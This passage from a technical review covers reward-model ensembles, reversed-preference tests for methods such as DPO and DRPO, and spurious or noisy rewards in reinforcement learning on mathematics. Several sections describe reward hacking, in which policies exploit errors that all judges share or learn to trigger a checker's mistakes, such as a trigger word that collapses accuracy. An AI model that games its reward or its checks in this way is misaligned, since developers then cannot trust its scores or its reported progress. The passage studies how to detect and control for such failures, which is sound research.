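Each figure is a share of all the comparisons that the pair generated, which was 5,000 per pair for the first row and 1,600 for the others. Training more than doubled the share of reversed comparisons that the variance test can find, and the advantage was larger for clear preferences. The untrained pair produced more reversals overall, but most of them had variances too low to count as candidates.

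This matters if labels are scarce. Reversals made up 29.7% of the trained pair's candidates. A developer who labelled the untrained pair's comparisons at random would have found that 34.3% were reversals, although some of those may be near-ties. Filtering the comparisons by variance would have raised the rate to roughly 44%, if about a tenth of the labelled comparisons passed the threshold. The game finds more errors per generated comparison, but on these figures it does not find more per label. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the ensemble on the errors they found, so it is still unknown whether the search produces a better judge.

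### When judges share their errors

All of these uses of an ensemble assume that its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them err together, which happens with probability

3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

If three judges are each wrong on 20% of comparisons and their errors are independent, a majority vote nearly halves the error rate. If all three share one flaw and err on the same comparisons, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and every vote is unanimous.

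Real judges fall somewhere between these cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a standard formula for the number of independent judges that J correlated ones are worth:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten language-model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had a correlation of 0.391 and was worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding judges does not help for long, because at these correlations even an unlimited panel would be worth only 4.9 and 2.6 judges.

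The ensemble of Formenti and colleagues appears to have the same problem. Each member disagreed with the oracle on about 25% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of five such judges would be wrong about 10% of the time, but the ensemble was wrong 24.3% of the time. The members shared no training prompts, so separate data did little to make their errors independent. Part of the remaining error may be noise in the oracle's labels, which no ensemble could predict.

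Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested what makes reward models differ. They pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seed and turned each into five reward models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed pre-training runs gave better training signals than ensembles that varied only the later fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models.

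Some errors persisted in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock answer formats. Training pushes the policy toward answers that all the judges overrate, so even a rare shared error can matter.

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the shared error, and the judge's own error. Averaging many judges shrinks their individual errors but leaves the shared error intact. Disagreement between judges reflects only their individual errors, because the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Raising an answer's quality and lowering the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so nobody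 can tell from the scores alone whether an answer is good or every judge overrates it. That requires outside evidence, such as human labels. A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute because its own errors look just like errors that the ensemble shares.

Complete reversal is the limiting case. The table shows this case for the pair A and B, with g* = 0.8 and an ensemble of five judges that are each either correct or exactly reversed. The last two columns show how often the best policy gives A at β = 1, first when the developer averages the five rewards and then when the developer uses the worst-case objective of Fisch and colleagues.

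| Reversed judges | Average probability for A | Variance | A, averaged rewards | A, worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.058 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.086 | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.086 | 43% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.058 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 20% | 20% |

Pessimism prevents harm as long as one judge is sound, but a single reversed judge cancels all the benefit of training. Disagreement among the judges makes a mix of sound and reversed judges easy to detect. With one reversed judge, the variance is already higher than on 99% of the held-out comparisons in Formenti and colleagues' first test. When all five judges are reversed, they agree perfectly, and neither pessimism nor measuring disagreement offers any protection.

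Real judges vary a little even when they share a flaw, but this variation does not help reveal a full reversal. Replacing every prediction p with 1 − p leaves the variance unchanged, so the members of a fully reversed ensemble disagree with each other on exactly the same comparisons as the members of a sound one. Reversing the ensemble of Formenti and colleagues would give it an accuracy of 8% where variance is lowest and 40.6% where it is highest. A search for high variance would therefore send people to the comparisons on which the ensemble was least often wrong. Their labels would still contradict it about 59% of the time, so a modest batch would expose the reversal, but random comparisons would expose it sooner.

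## How a reversed-preference test is built and what it has shown

Most predictions about a fully reversed judge come from formulas, which can fail in practice when a run stops early, a cap limits the importance ratios, or the reference probabilities are wrong. A reversed-preference test checks those predictions on a real model. The test has no standard version, so experimenters have to design their own.

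### The procedure

1. Choose an oracle, a fixed function that gives a preference probability for any two answers. Within the test, its probabilities are the truth, g*.
2. Collect prompts and draw two answers to each from a reference policy whose probabilities the experimenter can compute.
3. Label each pair by a random draw from the oracle's probability.
4. Prepare five judges: a correct one (g*), one that always outputs one half, one that outputs random numbers, one reversed on a single topic, and one reversed everywhere (1 − g*).
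5. Train every method with every judge, keeping the prompts, pairs, labels, starting model and settings the same. Repeat with several random seeds.
6. Draw answers to new prompts from each trained policy and from the reference policy, and average the oracle's probability that the trained policy's answer wins.

The experimenter must know the oracle's probabilities, but those probabilities don't have to match human preferences. With human labels, nobody knows g*, so nobody can build a judge that outputs exactly 1 − g*. Reversing a learned judge would also reverse its mistakes, so if the judge agreed with 72% of human labels, its reversed version would still agree with 28%.

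Step 3 uses a random draw because always recording the oracle's favourite would change the true preference probabilities. A would then win every comparison with B instead of 80% of them, and a judge that output 0.8 for the pair would be wrong. The total preference of a policy that always gives A would be 0.75 instead of 0.65.

The experimenter can also get the reference policy wrong by accident. Developers often generate text with settings that cut off unlikely words or sharpen the model's probabilities. If the experimenter then computes importance ratios from the model's ordinary probabilities, those ratios use a different policy from the one that generated the text.

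Tuning can hide the effect of a bad judge. If the experimenter uses the oracle to pick the best checkpoint for each judge, the damage in the reversed runs will look mild, because the best checkpoint will be an early one that barely differs from the reference policy. If they use the judge's own scores, they may pick the most damaged checkpoint. It is safer to choose the settings once, using the correct judge, and keep them fixed.

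The final scores must come from the oracle because a reversed judge rates the policy trained on it as highly as a sound judge rates a good policy. An automatic oracle makes it easy to score many comparisons, and with 2,500 independent ones, chance typically moves the average by no more than 0.01.

The judges that output one half or random numbers are controls because their outputs contain no information about the answers. If a method improves on the reference policy with one of these judges, the gain must come from the labels or from some other effect of training.

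### What each method should do

The table below gives predictions for a simple version of the test. Every prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each half the time, and the oracle prefers A with probability 0.8. One prompt in ten is about the topic on which the fourth judge is reversed. The figures are true total preferences at β = 0.5, with unlimited labels, the correct reference policy and no cap on the importance ratios. An unchanged policy scores 0.50, and always giving A scores 0.65.

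| Method | Correct judge | Always one half | Reversed on one topic | Reversed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based training | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| DPO on human labels | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| IPO on human labels | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DPO on labels drawn by the judge | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| General preference model, fixed opponent | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
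| DRPO | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Worst-case ensemble, all five judges altered | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Worst-case ensemble, one of five judges altered | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

These numbers are calculated from the formulas and are not experimental results. "Human labels" means the oracle's labels, which stand in for people's. Values can be compared within a row but not between rows, because β has a different scale in different methods. For example, DRPO's 0.54 against DPO's 0.63 does not mean that DRPO is the weaker method.

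For the methods with a single judge, a judge that draws a new random number at every call should give the same results on average as one that always outputs one half, though individual runs will vary more. A judge that draws one random score per answer and keeps it, however, has firm but arbitrary preferences, and PPO would train the model to follow them.

Two of the rows also test the experiment itself. DPO on human labels should produce the same policy in all four columns, apart from variation between seeds, so any consistent difference means the judge is affecting a method that shouldn't use it. PPO-based training with the fully reversed judge should clearly harm the policy. If it doesn't, the policy has probably not moved far enough from the reference for the test to be informative about the other methods.

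Reversing preferences on one topic barely changes the average scores or a judge's overall accuracy. With PPO-based training, the overall score drops only from 0.63 to 0.61, but the score on the affected topic is 0.37.

In the last row, one uninformative judge out of five is enough to stop a worst-case ensemble from learning anything. No change of policy raises that judge's score, so none improves the worst case. One fully reversed judge has the same effect, so this test could not distinguish the two faults.

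### Ignoring a judge and correcting it

The conference slides by Xu and colleagues include a table of which methods are robust to which errors. DPO and DRPO both get a tick for robustness to a wrong reward model, and IPO and DRPO both get one for a wrong preference model. But DPO and IPO are immune to a reversed judge only because they never consult a separate one, so they cannot benefit from a good judge either. (DRPO also has a tick for a wrong reference policy, although its guarantee needs either the judge or the reference policy to be right.)

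IPO and DRPO have identical rows in the table of predictions. If labels are plentiful and cover every answer, testing with more reversed judges would not distinguish a method that ignores the judge from one that corrects it.

The experimenter can separate them by leaving one kind of answer out of the labelled data and checking whether a correct judge helps. Suppose the reference policy gives a third answer, C, 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, and that people prefer C to either with probability 0.9. A dataset of 50 pairs will contain no C about 37% of the time. Suppose this happens and the labels on A and B are representative. The next table gives C's share of the trained policy's answers at β = 0.1.

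| Method | Correct judge | Always one half | Reversed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO on human labels | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DRPO, stated objective | 19% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

IPO learns nothing about C, whose share falls slightly only because A's rises. With the correct judge, DRPO raises the share of C, the better answer, although no labels cover it. With the reversed judge, C's share falls almost to zero because there are no residuals on C to correct the judge's score.

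This comparison shows that DRPO uses the judge, but not that the correction repairs the judge's errors. To test the correction, the experimenter can run DRPO twice with the reversed judge on the fully labelled version of the test, setting the importance ratios to zero in the second run. This removes the correction, so total preference should fall from 0.54 to 0.46, the figure for a general preference model. Because the runs are otherwise identical, a drop of that size would show that the correction had been preventing the harm.

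A wrong reference policy shows the difference between the methods more simply when they are used to evaluate a policy instead of training one. In the earlier example, where the developer wrongly believed that the reference gave A 80% of the time, importance sampling estimated 0.41 with any judge, while the doubly robust method gave the correct estimate of 0.65 when the judge was right. This comparison doesn't work as well for training, because the KL penalty then pulls the policy toward the wrong reference. If the developer substitutes a reference that gives A only 10% of the time and β is 0.5, IPO and DRPO with a correct judge both produce a policy that gives A 17% of the time.

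### Why a random judge is a milder test

A single formula covers the correct, uninformative and reversed judges:

ĝ = ½ + λ(g* − ½).

Setting λ to 1 gives the correct judge, 0 gives the one that always outputs one half, and −1 gives the reversed one. The direct method averages the judge's outputs, so it estimates total preference as ½ + λ(p* − ½), where p* is the true value. Its bias is

(λ − 1)(p* − ½).

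At λ = 0, where the judge always outputs one half, the bias is −(p* − ½). At λ = −1, where the judge is reversed, it is −2(p* − ½). The reversed judge therefore has exactly twice the bias and four times the squared bias, for any policy and any preferences. A judge that outputs uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 averages one half, so it also corresponds to λ = 0.

For a policy with a true total preference of 0.65, the direct estimate is 0.50 with a random judge and 0.35 with a reversed one. A developer using the random judge could not tell whether the policy was better than the reference, and a developer using the reversed judge would conclude that it was worse.

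The factor of two also applies to whatever bias remains after an incomplete correction. Suppose a cap on the importance ratios, or some other fault, lets only a fraction k of the correction through. The corrected estimates are then

- ½ + k(p* − ½) with a random judge,
- ½ + (2k − 1)(p* − ½) with a reversed judge.

With a random judge, a policy better than the reference scores above one half as long as any of the correction remains, but with a reversed judge, at least half of the correction must remain or the estimate ranks the better policy below the reference. An experiment that uses only a random judge can show that a correction is incomplete, but it cannot produce this ranking error.

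The two judges also add different amounts of noise. The average squared residual for a pair is ¼ if the judge always outputs one half and ⅓ if it outputs uniform random numbers, whatever people prefer. For a reversed judge it is

1 − 3g*(1 − g*),

which is ¼ when people split evenly and 1 when they agree unanimously. The reversed judge is noisier than the random one on any pair where people lean more than two to one. On nearly unanimous pairs its average squared residual is about three times as large.

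### The IMDb experiment

Xu and colleagues came closest to this test in an experiment with film reviews from the IMDb dataset. Their oracle was a public sentiment classifier, which gives the probability s that a text's sentiment is positive. They converted s into a reward, log(s/(1 − s)), and used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn rewards into preference probabilities. For example, a review with s = 0.9 beats one with s = 0.5 with probability 0.9.

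For the reference policy, they fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a small public language model with 125 million parameters, on 25,000 reviews. The reference policy wrote two continuations for each prompt, which was the first five words of a review. They drew each pair's label at random according to the oracle's probability, as in step 3, and then trained a target policy on those labels with DPO.

To find the target policy's true total preference, they had both policies continue 25,000 new openings and averaged the oracle's probabilities, which gave 0.681. With that many comparisons, the error from chance should be no more than about 0.003.

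Xu and colleagues then tested how well the doubly robust estimator could recover this number from smaller samples of labelled pairs. They ran four versions of the experiment, one for each combination of a right or wrong judge and a right or wrong reference policy. The right judge was the oracle, and the wrong one drew a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The right reference policy was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. They averaged the squared error over 500 simulations.

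The results fit the pattern that double robustness predicts. The error was by far the largest when both components were wrong, and it barely fell beyond 800 pairs. It was much smaller when either component was right, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were right.

The result is limited evidence about reversed judges for two reasons. First, the wrong judge was random, which biases the direct method's estimate half as much as a reversed judge would. At a true value of 0.681, the method would estimate 0.50 with the random judge and 0.319 with a reversed one. Second, Xu and colleagues trained the policy on accurate labels and used the wrong judge only to evaluate it, so the experiment did not test whether DRPO can train a good policy with a wrong judge.

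Neither the paper nor the slides report a run with a reversed judge. The training experiments on summaries and dialogue used ordinary learned judges, and the reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019 was an accident with no comparison run. The predictions for DRPO in the table therefore still need an experimental test.

### An error that stops shrinking

Xu and colleagues repeated the IMDb experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a public model with seven billion parameters. The table gives the mean squared errors, rounded to four decimal places. The last column is the square root of the error at 3,000 pairs, which puts it on the same scale as total preference.

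| Judge | Reference policy | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs | Typical error at 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Random | Right | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 | 0.13 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 | 0.09 |
| Random | Wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 | 0.21 |

An unbiased estimator's mean squared error is all variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of records, so six times as many pairs should cut the error to a sixth. Between 500 and 3,000 pairs, the error in the first row falls by a factor of 5.7, almost exactly as expected, while the error in the third row falls by a factor of 8.

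The second row, with the random judge and the right reference policy, matters most for a reversed-preference test, and its error falls by a factor of only 1.5. Between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, the error drops by 1%, from 0.01676 to 0.01659, where the theory predicts a drop of a third. It appears to be levelling off near 0.0166, or perhaps slightly lower, since the constant-floor curve that best fits the four values has a floor of about 0.014. These two figures imply a lasting bias of 0.12 to 0.13.

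Xu and colleagues do not explain this. They mention clipping and high variance as general limitations of the method, but don't connect either to this row.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If these results also average 500 simulations, as those for the small model do, chance should typically move the last figure in the row by less than 0.001. An error in the value taken as true is also unlikely, because it would have kept the figures in every row from falling below the same level, and the first row falls to 0.0004. The random judge's extra noise cannot be the cause, because such noise averages out as the amount of data grows.

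Clipping fits the pattern well. In this experiment, Xu and colleagues clipped the importance ratio at 100 when the reference policy was right and at 40 when it was wrong. Clipping brings back part of a wrong judge's bias but does no lasting harm when the judge is right, so it should set a lower limit on the values in the second row but not in the first or third.

The earlier example of a 100-token answer, with each token 5% more probable than under the reference policy, would have a ratio above the cap of 100. The first row also contains indirect evidence that the ratios varied widely. Its variance per record is about 1.1, and random labels can produce a variance that large only if the ratios have a standard deviation of at least 2.6 around an average of at most 1.

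Other faults could produce the same pattern. If the target policy favours reviews that the reference policy almost never writes, 3,000 records will rarely contain one, and the correction will miss them with or without a cap. The "right" reference policy would also be slightly wrong if the continuations were generated with settings that don't match the computed probabilities.

Raising the cap would help distinguish these explanations. If clipping is the cause, the floor should drop as the cap rises, though variance would increase. If the floor does not move, the reference probabilities or the coverage of the data are more likely causes. The average of the uncapped ratios provides another check, since it should be close to 1 if the reference policy is right and the records cover the target policy's answers.

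The size of the floor matters for a reversed judge. The paper gives only one true value, 0.681, with no separate figure for the larger model. If that value holds for both models, the random judge alone has a bias of −0.181, and the correction removed only about a third of it. With both components wrong, the corrected estimate had a squared error of 0.046, which is worse than the error of about 0.033 for the uncorrected direct method with a random judge.

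Any bias left by clipping, poor coverage or wrong reference probabilities would double with a reversed judge. In the second row, the bias would grow to roughly 0.25, and the squared error could not fall below about 0.06. The corrected estimate would settle near 0.43, so a developer with accurate labels, the right reference policy and plenty of data would conclude that a policy people prefer 68% of the time was worse than the one it started from. If the larger model's true value were 0.9 instead, about 70% of the correction would have remained, and the estimate with a reversed judge would be around 0.65, which is too low but still above one half.

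Running the same experiment with 1 − g* in place of the random numbers would show which of these happens. It would require no new labels or training, because the oracle, the policies and the labelled pairs would stay the same.

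## When training succeeds on wrong rewards

Training can improve a model for reasons unrelated to what the judge rewards, so improvement under a wrong judge does not show that the training method is robust. The best-studied cases come from mathematics, where developers can replace the learned judge with a checker, a program that marks each answer right or wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

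### Mathematics with random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a public model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and each answer receives a reward of 0 or 1. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage,

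(reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The researchers used no KL penalty.

The test was MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, on which the untrained model scored 49.4%. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
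| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches that most common answer, using only questions where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed expression, whatever is in the box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Changing the probability of heads to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% gave similar gains, though at different speeds.

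Other models behaved differently. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and eight models without its specialised training. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo2 models gained substantially only from correct rewards, and the Llama 3 models stayed roughly the same or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. A researcher who had tested only Qwen2.5-Math could have concluded that GRPO tolerates almost any error in the reward.

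### Habits already in the model

Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior in the Qwen models that training might be bringing out. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with any of the weak or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and random rewards eventually raised it to 95.6%.

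If accuracy had stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, that last increase would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%. The increase would then account for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.

Direct interventions suggest that code causes some of the improvement. Forcing each answer to begin "Let's solve this using Python" raised the model's score by 15 points without training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Code cannot be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. Rewarding answers just for avoiding long repetitions also helped the Qwen2.5-Math models.

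### The optimiser's clipping rule

A model's habits explain which changes would help it, but random rewards should not favour any habit. When a coin toss sets the reward, an answer's advantage averages zero, so increases and decreases in its probability should cancel. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to GRPO's clipping rule, which PPO also uses.

GRPO makes several updates with each batch of answers. In each update, it divides every token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the batch. (Shao and colleagues call this an importance ratio too, but its denominator doesn't come from the reference policy.) In these experiments, once the ratio passed 1.2, the optimiser discarded updates that would raise the token's probability further but kept those that would lower it. Below 0.8, it did the opposite. With random rewards, the upward and downward updates cancel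 between 0.8 and 1.2, and outside that range only the updates that move the ratio back towards it remain.

The rule restrains rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 2% hits the upper limit at 2.4%, while a token at 85% can never hit it, because it would need to reach 102%. It is therefore harder for rare tokens to become more likely, and the model concentrates on what it already tended to write.

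When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain across several runs. This supports their account, but the comparison had flaws. Two of their three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to one eighth. With the third, results varied so widely that some runs reached high accuracy by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this explanation. They derive bounds on the clipping effect and conclude that it is not a meaningful learning signal under random rewards. In their account, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, so the model spreads its probability over fewer answers, but this alone does not make the answers better. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses random rewards to isolate clipping's effect on entropy, and attributes the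 decrease to the upper clipping limit.

In both accounts, clipping concentrates the model on its existing preferences, and the result depends on whether those preferences are good. The accounts differ on whether clipping causes the improvement. Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the claim that the effect is specific to Qwen2.5-Math. But they note that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes damaged it.

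### Test questions the model had already seen

Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen the test questions during pre-training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked this by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

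Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long arithmetic expressions that they had generated at random, so that no model could have seen them. Correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, quickly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems.

The first experiment is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. The second is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains, because the new problems are also of a different kind. Habits that help with a geometry problem may be useless for a long chain of divisions. The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME, a harder competition, leave the same doubt. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions, but on the 2025 questions, which postdate the models,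 no reward other than the correct one added more than 4.5. Either memorisation or habits suited only to familiar kinds of question would produce this pattern.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation as the explanation for gains from wrong rewards, and identifies layers in Qwen models that appear to switch them from reasoning to recall. However, it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model solved by adopting a better habit.

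### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may come from scoring the untrained model too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most reported much lower starting scores than the models' developers or standard evaluations did. Some trained models scored below the properly measured starting model. The causes they suggest include unsuitable prompts, overly short answer limits and programs that failed to extract correct answers.

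The appendix to *Spurious Rewards* shows how much the prompt affects scores. Moving the instruction to reason step by step from the system prompt to the user's message, and using a generic system prompt instead, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 63.2%. A passage of meaningless placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, almost as much as training on random rewards did.

Training from either of the first two prompts led to similar final scores, so we can reasonably measure the gains from 63.2% instead. The gains are then 15.3 points for correct rewards, 10.3 for incorrect rewards, 7.6 for random rewards and zero for the format reward. Wu and colleagues likewise found that most of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the chat template, the fixed layout in which it receives a question.

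A low starting score therefore explains much of the effect, but not all. In the first version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to mathematical reasoning that training had drawn out. In the February 2026 revision, they added that random rewards can produce large gains without any real improvement in capability.

### The theory of a noisy checker

A simple theory predicts when an unreliable checker should help or harm. A checker's true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the checker's errors depend only on c, then

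expected reward = false-positive rate + J · c,

where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The first term is the same for every answer, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group average. Only J tells right answers from wrong ones.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Learning at full speed |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Slower learning |
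| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No direction |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | Learning in the wrong direction |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | Learning from a fully reversed checker |

If the checker flips its verdict at rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε. Flipping preference labels at that rate shrinks a preference by the same factor.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a prediction about training over time. If p is the share of wrong answers to a question, GRPO on average changes it at the rate

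−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the answers are right, J/σ is 2 for a perfect checker and about 0.6 for the checker with rates of 0.7 and 0.4, so learning starts at about 30% of the full speed. Any positive J eventually drives wrong answers to zero, and any negative J drives right answers to zero. A question that the model never answers correctly stays unsolved, because there is nothing to reinforce.

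The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning depends on unlimited training without a KL penalty. Under the penalised objective used earlier, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). With β = 0.5 and a starting accuracy of 50%, accuracy levels off at 88% for a perfect checker (J = 1), 65% for J = 0.3 and 35% for J = −0.3, and longer training doesn't change these limits.

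### Experiments with unreliable checkers

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of J's sign by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while corrupting the checker's verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The experiment tested a mostly reversed reward and included comparison runs, which OpenAI's 2019 accident lacked.

The size of J was a less reliable guide. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports this experiment's results at J = 0.3. The model reached 16.0% accuracy when the checker mostly rejected right answers and 14.6% when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8% under a clean checker.

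Their survey also includes an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score only slightly, from 75.9% with clean rewards to 72.0%. At 50%, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30% flips, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Qwen's apparent tolerance may come partly from the same habits and memorised questions that helped it under random rewards.

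Ordinary faulty checkers seem to have a positive J. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some incorrect programs. As the theory predicts, training did not make wrong answers more common in any of three model families. But nearly half of the reward that the tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in particular tasks.

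Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, used the two error rates to correct the rewards. Both of their corrections improved training, with artificial errors and with naturally occurring ones. As with flipped labels, how well such a correction works depends on how accurate the assumed error rates are.

Training can still fail when J is positive at the start if the model can learn to trigger the checker's mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) added such mistakes deliberately and found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome well. In the controlled experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly".

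A high J does not rule this out, because J depends on the model's current answers as well as on the checker. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts every answer with the trigger word, and 1% of wrong answers contain that word. J is then 0.99. Once the model puts the word in every answer, the checker accepts everything and J falls to zero, so measuring J only before training would not reveal the problem.

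### Why incorrect rewards can help when a reversed checker harms

In theory, a negative J should make a model worse, but training with the incorrect reward used by Shao and colleagues raised a model's score by 24 points. Separating the training questions from the test questions mostly resolves this conflict.

Suppose a model answers a training question correctly 20% of the time, gives a popular wrong answer 40% of the time, and produces unfinished or garbled attempts the other 40%. The incorrect reward is given only for the popular wrong answer, so the true-positive rate is zero, the false-positive rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and J is −0.5. The theory therefore predicts that training will make the model worse at this question.

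Training on wrong labels should make unfinished attempts rarer, and this can carry over to other questions. Suppose the model completes 60% of its attempts at a new test question and 80% of the completed ones are right, so its accuracy is 48%. If it learns to complete every attempt and 80% are still right, its accuracy rises to 80%. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism matches what Shao and colleagues suggest. They note that a wrong label is often close to the true answer, so the reward can reinforce largely correct reasoning, and that the model must produce an answer the checker can read to earn the reward.

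A fully reversed checker gives no such help. It rewards garbled attempts as much as careful mistakes, so it does not train the model to finish. Wu and colleagues used inverted rewards of this kind, which did the damage that the theory predicts.

When rewards are random, J is zero, so the basic theory predicts no average change. But the theory leaves out clipping, which can move the model even when the rewards carry no information. Individual runs can also drift. Neither effect is evidence that the training method has corrected a wrong reward.

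### Controls for a test with wrong judges

These results come from checkers that mark answers right or wrong, but a reversed-preference test is open to the same mistakes. PPO uses the same kind of clipping, and preference training can also bring out habits the base model already has.

A random-reward run is the most direct control. The experimenter keeps everything else unchanged, as in the earlier test procedure, and counts only what a method gains beyond the random run. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random rewards, and incorrect rewards added 2.7 more. With 500 test questions, a single score typically varies by about 2 points by chance, so the 2.7-point difference may not reflect a real effect. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 recommends this kind of baseline as a diagnostic.

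A judge that gives every answer the same score cannot replace one that scores at random. In GRPO, equal rewards make every advantage zero, so the model never changes and the run doesn't reveal the optimiser's side effects. Shao and colleagues confirmed this by setting the probability of a reward to zero. The random run also needs enough time, because some of the reward probabilities they tested took much longer than others to produce a gain.

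Testing several model families guards against mistaking one model's behavior for a property of the method. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math count as one family because they share pre-training data. A better test would use models with different data, such as Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and report each one separately, because an average could hide a large gain in one family and losses in the others.

The test questions should be new to the models. Experimenters can write them after the models' release or generate them automatically, and can check older sets with the partial-question test of Wu and colleagues. New questions should still resemble the intended task. Otherwise, if the gain disappears, the reason could be the change in task rather than the models' memory of the earlier questions.

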